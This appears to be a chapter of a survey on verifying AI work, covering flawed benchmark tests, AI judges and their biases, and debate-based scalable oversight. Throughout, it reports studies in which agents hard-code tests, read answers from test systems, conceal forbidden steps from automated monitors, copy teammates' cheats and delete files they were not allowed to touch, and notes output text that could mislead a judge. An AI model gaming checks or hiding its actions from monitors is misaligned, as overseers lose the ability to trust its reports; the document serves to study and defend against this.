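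The models in this experiment are old, and exercises with poor tests account for much of the effect. But the argument itself doesn't depend on either, and later work found the same pattern in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to an answer that passes only after many attempts. If one attempt in *N* passes, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is

(1 − *p*) × *f* × *N*

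where *p* is again the share of attempts that are correct. Even with *f* at only 1%, an answer that passes once in 50 attempts has about an even chance of being wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more wrong ones among the problems that had needed more attempts. AI judges who rechecked them underestimated the problem.

Anyone who receives an accepted answer should therefore ask how many attempts it took. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) goes further by measuring a verifier's errors and then choosing how many attempts to make, how often to check them and how much to rely on the verdicts.

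### Passing the tests and getting merged

Stroebl and colleagues noticed that wrong programs that passed the tests were also worse written than correct ones. Their naming and comments matched the instructions less well. This matters for real software because people have to maintain the code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much these decisions vary, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have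 rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches passed the tests even though they didn't solve the reported problem or broke code elsewhere in the project. The maintainers also rejected patches that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to catch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

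The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the faults. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. It also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When it counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. All five models are now more than a year old, so "roughly half" is probably not the right figure for current ones, but the study is still evidence that test scores and acceptability can differ widely.

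### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had picked out 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers had reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct patch didn't need. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a different function fails immediately.
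- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One original patch had fixed three faults at once. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of all 500, more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. METR found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch, though its sample was small and it wasn't looking specifically at problems that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI's method was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since a model seldom fails those.

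Models could sometimes pass the flawed tests anyway because they had seen the answers in training, so passing such a test reflected memory more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes.

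OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. In eight months, leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed some broken tasks too, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

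### How models game a check

The function that tests only for divisibility by 4 could be an honest mistake. A model with access to the three test years could also write a function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year. This function would pass all the tests without applying the leap-year rule. An AI agent that can use a computer has more options, such as editing the tests, changing the scoring program or searching for the answers online.

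*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and the scorer checks only whether the text is right. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. In the other passing attempts, they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the text directly from the test system's files. A stern prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

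The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

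Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is very unlikely to be chance. Gray Swan also counts forbidden shortcuts that don't involve fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures therefore describe a model's general tendency to take forbidden shortcuts, and they can't be used directly as *f* for a particular test suite.

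AI agents can cheat more often when they work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% did the same. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Teams that let agents see each other's work should probably remove detected cheats from the shared record instead of just marking them as rejected.

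All these rates depend on detecting the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI model to read records of what agents did, and describes the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by planting shortcuts in the tasks. Because the researchers know where these shortcuts are, software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This method doesn't directly measure how often agents take shortcuts that nobody planted, but it allows a fair comparison between models.

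### When the model is better than the key

Astra scored 49 out of 50 in *TheoPhysEval* after corrections to the reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked closely and consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The only problem it failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended answer relies on interpreting the question's terms loosely.

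As models improve, errors in an answer key are likely to cause more correct answers to be marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of 1,000 questions, and that a wrong answer from the model never matches the key. A model that is right 60% of the time then gets 424 answers marked wrong, and only 24 of them are correct, so an examiner can usually believe the key. A model that is right 98% of the time gets 59 marked wrong, and the key is wrong on about 39 of these, or two thirds.

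An examiner who rechecks only the disagreements will also miss errors that the model and the answer key share. Such errors are more likely when both relied on the same flawed paper, or when the contributor worked out the solution with an AI model, as some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* did. Rechecking also required experts in each field, so checking against the key stayed quick only where the key and the model agreed.

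### Making tests stronger

The simplest improvement is to keep some tests hidden. If a model can see only the tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, a function that recognises just 2000 and 2024 as leap years will pass them, but it will fail a final check that includes other leap years. HumanEval+ shows that extra hidden tests expose faults the original suite missed. Stroebl and colleagues add that they would have missed these faults if they had used the same tests to select programs and to score them. Hiding tests during a task isn't enough if the model saw the answers in training, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

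Developers can also automatically generate unusual inputs, called *edge cases*. The divisible-by-4 function goes wrong on edge cases such as years at the turn of a century. But somebody has to supply the correct result for every generated input, usually from a slower program they already trust.

*Property-based tests* avoid this by checking a rule that must hold for every input. For example, any 400 consecutive years in the modern calendar contain exactly 97 leap years. A program can pick a thousand starting years at random and count the leap years the function reports in the 400 years from each, without a list of which years are leap years. The divisible-by-4 function gives 100 and fails. One rule is rarely enough, because a function could pick the wrong 97 years and still pass, so testers combine several. Property-based tests work well for code with clear mathematical rules, but much less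 well for something like the layout of a web page.

Stricter tests can also reject more good work, as some of the checking programs in VerifierBench did. Testers therefore need to try a new suite on known correct solutions, ideally including some that take an unusual approach, as well as on wrong ones.

AI models can help find the flaws. For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests, inspected the code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, while a separate group of software engineers labelled 249. The two disagreed most about tests that were too lenient, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark and the process with AI agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice because they leave no failed attempt to investigate,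 so a reviewer has to work out which wrong solutions would pass.

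## AI models that judge other models' work

Legal summaries and research plans can be good or bad in too many ways for anyone to write a test suite for them, so someone has to read them. An *AI judge* is a language model that grades outputs, compares them or looks for faults in them. It can read almost anything a person can and needs only written instructions. But its verdict, like the work it judges, comes from a language model, so it can sound right and still be wrong.

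### From a prompt to a verdict

The judge receives a prompt that contains its instructions and the output. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable judges' verdicts are, the prompt includes a safety policy, a user's request and a model's response, and the judge classifies the response as safe or unsafe. In another version, the judge rates the response from 1 to 5, and the prompt describes what the numbers mean. The policy serves as the specification, and evaluators call a list of grading criteria like this a *rubric*. If somebody already knows the right answer, the prompt can include it as a reference, and the judge only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

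Scores are convenient, but an AI judge may give nearly every output the same one. Evaluators can instead show the judge two outputs at a time and ask which is better. These comparisons produce a ranking, but even the top-ranked output may not be good enough to use. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), each AI judge scored research proposals from 1 to 5 on six qualities, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

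Several judges can also vote. If three judges each accept 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts 99.3% of correct outputs and only 2.8% of wrong ones. Real panels can disagree much more than in this example. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for making modified models safer, used three judges from different model families, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. When the researchers rescored the same responses with one judge at a time, the measured effect on some models' safety changed from an improvement to a deterioration, or the reverse.

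If a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, a judge that looks only at the final answer would accept it, while a judge that checks each step should object to the method. Checking every step gives the judge more chances to notice a mistake, but also more chances to object to something correct. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of correct 20-step solutions.

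Some developers skip the separate judge and have a model check itself, either by asking it to look again or by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Sampling can catch a slip that occurs in one answer out of ten, but in *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that these methods measure whether the model agrees with itself, and that a mistake learned in training will appear in every sample. They also cite experiments in which models often made their answers worse when trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

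### What AI judges do well

AI judges can read far more than people can. The panel in *Safety Direction Adapter* labelled nearly 276,000 items. A person spending one minute on each would need more than two years of full-time work.

AI judges also don't get tired or impatient. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed and ran experiments, and an AI monitor read the code before each one could start and again after any change. The human researchers who contributed ideas to the study earned $150 an hour. At that rate, having one of them read code for half an hour for each of the 1,601 runs would have cost about $120,000. One of the AI agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run.

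On many tasks, the verdicts are also fairly accurate. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests whether AI systems that control robots recognise dangers, compared AI judges' verdicts with the consensus of two human experts. On one set of 100 responses, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each accepted three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%). In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people labelled 40 messages without seeing the AI judges' labels, and chose the same label for 33 of them.

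Simple agreement rates can be misleading, though, when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with a human expert's safety labels 72.2% of the time. A judge that always gave the most common label would have agreed 79.6% of the time. On the 11 items that the expert had labelled as risky, the judge's label never matched. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*,

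κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The judge that missed the risky items had a kappa of 0.14. By contrast, in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, two different judges each agreed with human labels about 82% of the time and had a kappa of 0.67. Both did worst on the kind of label where the human annotators agreed least with each other, so some of their apparent errors may be real differences of opinion.

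### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's *t* and *f* depend on the problem, the judge and the generator (the model that wrote the answer). The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both generators and judges. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges then assessed eight of each model's answers per problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers counted a problem as hard if most attempts at it failed.

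Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but *f* showed no clear trend with difficulty. Judges seem to reject more correct answers on hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and they then reject a correct answer that differs from it. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved this kind of mistake.

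The generator's strength mainly affected *f*. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference wasn't simply due to the strong model failing on harder problems.

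Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. For example, someone who solves *x*² = 3*x* by dividing both sides by *x* gets *x* = 3 and misses the solution *x* = 0. Every later line can follow correctly, and substituting 3 into the equation confirms it. A judge has to notice the missing solution, because there is no contradiction to find.

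The effect on users can be large. The following examples assume, for simplicity, that the judge accepts every correct answer. If a weak model is right half the time and *f* is 0.32, checking raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 76%. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and *f* is 0.83, checking raises the share from 90% to just under 92%. The strong model's accepted answers are still more reliable, but very little of that reliability comes from the judge.

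A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose almost in proportion to its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge helped little on very hard problems or on answers from strong generators.

All these models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But the main patterns also appeared in reasoning models and in a larger model with 235 billion parameters.

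### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

People often recognise a name that they couldn't have remembered unprompted. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same in language models. They measure generation by how often a model gives the right answer, and verification by

(1 − *α*)*t* + *α*(1 − *f*) − max(*α*, 1 − *α*)

where *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The first two terms give the share of proposed answers that the model judges correctly. The last term subtracts what it would have scored by always giving the verdict that is right more often.

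To control what the models knew, researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, but with enough training they could usually do both. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly, so the gap between verification and generation reopened.

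More worryingly, after models were trained on an updated answer, they gave it when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The training data did not mark the old answer as wrong. Commercial models made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model that checks a report from memory could therefore approve an outdated figure.

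GPT-5.4 was better at checking basketball scores from around 2013 than at recalling them. It gave the right score about half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two friends disagree about a score, and one of them is right, they can ask the model about each claim. It will accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. GPT-5.4 did both tasks poorly for much older games and well for recent ones. More reasoning did not close the gap between recalling and checking.

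### Whether better generators make better judges

The advances that improve generation may also improve judging, so that checking keeps up without special effort. Some evidence supports this, since models that solve more problems are generally better judges, and models can confirm facts they can't yet recall. But the advantage of judging over answering is largest in a middle range, where the model has learned enough to recognise a right answer but not enough to produce it reliably. The advantage then shrinks as the model gets better at answering, and a second check by the same model adds little.

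A judge can also become less useful as the generator improves and makes fewer errors, even if the judge's own error rates stay the same. GPT-5.4's rates on the basketball scores are *t* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.12. When half of the proposed scores are wrong, it judges 84% correctly, compared with 50% from accepting everything. When only a tenth are wrong, it judges about 81% correctly, but accepting everything would be right 90% of the time. Such a judge is still worth using if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

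In practice, generators and judges improve together, and whether judges keep pace depends on which improves faster. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a newer judge will not always make up for subtler errors, especially on hard problems. A company that adopts a stronger generator should at least remeasure *f* on the new model's wrong answers.

### Favouritism, presentation and manipulation

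Lu and colleagues found a form of favouritism in which models accept more wrong answers when these resemble their own. Liu and colleagues list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of AI judges, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. But models do not always favour their own work. Davidson and colleagues point to earlier work in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* reports that when judges from other model families relabelled some of the messages, the original labels proved too lenient on only one of 52 messages from Claude models.

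The order in which a model sees two options can greatly affect which one it favors. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals experts would prefer, and swapping the proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Evaluators can reduce this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results, as *TASTE* did. A preference for longer answers is harder to remove, because the longer answer is still longer after a swap.

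The models in *TASTE* also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. The sample is small, but the result shows that judges may not follow their rubric.

Text in a model's output can also mislead the judge. The judge reads the output in the same prompt as its instructions, so the output could include a false statement that an examiner has already approved it, or text that looks like a new instruction. Agents can also hide what they did. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 runs, though the true rate could be higher because some cheating may have gone undetected. In some of the detected cases, an agent had concealed a forbidden step, such as using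 benchmark data, to get its method past the automated review. Another monitor compared each agent's written description with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially.

Training can produce similar behaviour if it rewards whatever an AI judge approves. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression and doesn't establish the cause.

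### When two judges make the same mistake

Requiring approval from two judges lowers *f* only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. The combined rate is the first judge's *f* multiplied by the share of its missed errors that the second judge also misses. If two judges each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs pass both. If they make nearly all the same mistakes, close to 10% still pass.

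| Share of the first judge's missed errors that the second also misses | Wrong outputs that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 10 |
| 20% (twice the chance rate) | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| Nearly 100% | Nearly 100 |

Choosing judges from different developers helps, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market closing prices, where each was right more than 90% of the time. Their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it checked, so the overlap there could be larger.

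Models may share mistakes because they learned from the same web pages. Judges can also miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to see than others. If one error in ten is too subtle for any judge to catch and every judge catches the rest, each judge has an *f* of 0.10 and a hundred judges catch no more errors than one does. Stronger generators may produce more of these subtle errors.

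Evaluators can measure the overlap using outputs whose correctness they already know. They take the wrong outputs that the first judge accepted and count how many the second also accepts. A second judge with a higher *f* overall can still be the better choice if it catches the errors that the first one misses.

### Research with a score and research without one

AI systems do best on tasks where results can be measured rather than judged by opinion. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Some benchmarks used AI judges, and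 others used fixed rules.

The scoring system made cheating difficult. An agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The overall score dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, and the system automatically disqualified any method that significantly reduced general ability. Another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement carried over. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

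The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But the comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

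*TASTE*, by contrast, tests how well models judge research proposals before there are any results. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

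Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models tested had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60%. But random guessing would less easily explain why Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Models have also done badly on other open-ended tests. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models on 1,099 real research proposals in *SoundnessBench* and found them persistently too optimistic about whether the methods were sound. An AI judge with this bias would waste computing power by approving the flawed experiments it is meant to stop. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none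 of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), recommends giving AI the research tasks where success is measured by a number anyone can check, which would free people to decide what is worth measuring. This seems sensible, but it leaves people with the decisions that AI judges currently help with least.

The ground truth in *TASTE* is also weaker than an answer key. It records which proposal experts preferred, but nobody ran the experiments to see which would have taught them more. Before discussion and filtering, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about how AI systems behave or different views of what matters. A model that disagrees with the experts is therefore not always wrong, but a model that performs near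 chance cannot replace their judgment.

Commenters on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. By one estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote out little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models also judged alone, and one commenter suggested letting several of them debate. The human results only partly support this idea. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% on judgments the researchers were highly confident in, but agreement across all judgments fell slightly, from 53% to 49%.

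## Using critique and debate to check a stronger model

Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges caught far fewer wrong answers from a strong model than from a weak one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), even frontier models missed many flaws that researchers had planted in experiment designs. People have the same difficulty with work outside their expertise. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger model. They use AI to search for the weak point in an answer, so that the judge has only a small question to settle.

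### Critique, debate and division

*Critique* is the simplest method. Suppose a model writes the checkout code for an online shop, and the reviewer can't follow all of it. A second model reads the code and reports that entering two coupons produces a negative price. The reviewer can check this within a minute by trying two coupons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist.

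A critic can also send its objections back to the model that wrote the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that strong models improved their answers using critiques from weaker ones, but that poor critiques reduced the benefit.

In a *debate*, two models argue for their own answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes these steps:

1. Both models see the question, and each gives an answer.
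2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. In training, one model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare Alaska and Bali fully, because each debater brings up only the point that matters most at that stage.

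The third method divides a large question into parts that a judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions: *factored cognition*, in which a person splits a task into manageable subtasks, and *iterated distillation and amplification*, which automates and extends a person's judgment. For a literature review with 200 references, a judge could check separately whether each cited paper supports its sentence, then whether the conclusion follows from those sentences. But small errors add up, as they do when a judge checks a solution step by step.

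### Settling a dispute by checking one step

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting primes. Suppose a judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test many. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob, her opponent, points to a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. This continues until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

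| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge now checks only whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and 20 are enough for a million.

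The same approach works for any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who checks finished answers can handle only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. If Alice writes out a calculation of *s* elementary steps and Bob points to a wrong one, the judge needs at most

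log₂ *s* + 3 bits

These are Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a billion steps, this comes to about 33 bits.

A dispute about ordinary software could narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the second disputes what a library function does, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

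Irving and colleagues call their mathematical results analogies, since real debates may not meet the conditions those results depend on. The judge must get the last step right, the debaters must compete instead of colluding, and the evidence must be impossible to fake. For example, a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody can show the coin. In a small experiment that met the evidence condition, two programs revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had to identify it. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

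The requirement that Bob be able to find the false half has caused the most trouble. The proofs meet it by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. One was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for AI debates is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the ambiguous statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no information about which meaning will be useful later.

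They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and none above *X* except itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, which is extremely hard. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can also say that the honest side's proof must contain an error somewhere.

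Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But in the physics debates, they saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which were also long and complicated.

The size of the problem depends on how many steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, the same 20 checks would find an error in a false argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or whose conclusions would hold despite many errors. They believe many important decisions can't be supported by either kind of argument. For example, an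 experienced doctor may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis without being able to justify it in steps that a patient could check.

Dividing a question into parts has the same weakness, since someone has to know which part to examine.

### Debating with probabilities

Theorists have tried to weaken the assumption of unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out this way can be far too long even for an AI to write.

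Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it as follows:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the judge also checks whether Bob's estimates for the parts fit his estimate for the whole.

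Bob no longer has to find the error. If Alice hides an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can lower his estimates a little, and Alice can't tell which estimates are wrong. Her guesses are then no better than chance, so on average she gains nothing by lying.

However, Bob can also defeat some true claims. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps and Bob gives each an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. The method therefore requires *stable* arguments, in which small changes in the estimates for the parts have little effect on the estimate for the whole. A claim with many independent pieces of evidence can meet this requirement. The judge rejects claims that have no stable argument, which keeps *f* low but also lowers *t*.

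An early version of *Avoiding Obfuscation* defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the method doesn't solve her original examples. Irving agreed that it's still unclear how often obfuscation arises in practice. He also said that the debaters need similar knowledge and ability, because a much stronger model could make arguments its opponent couldn't answer.

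Training also won't necessarily produce the best possible play that a theorem describes. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate with trained agents, and the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

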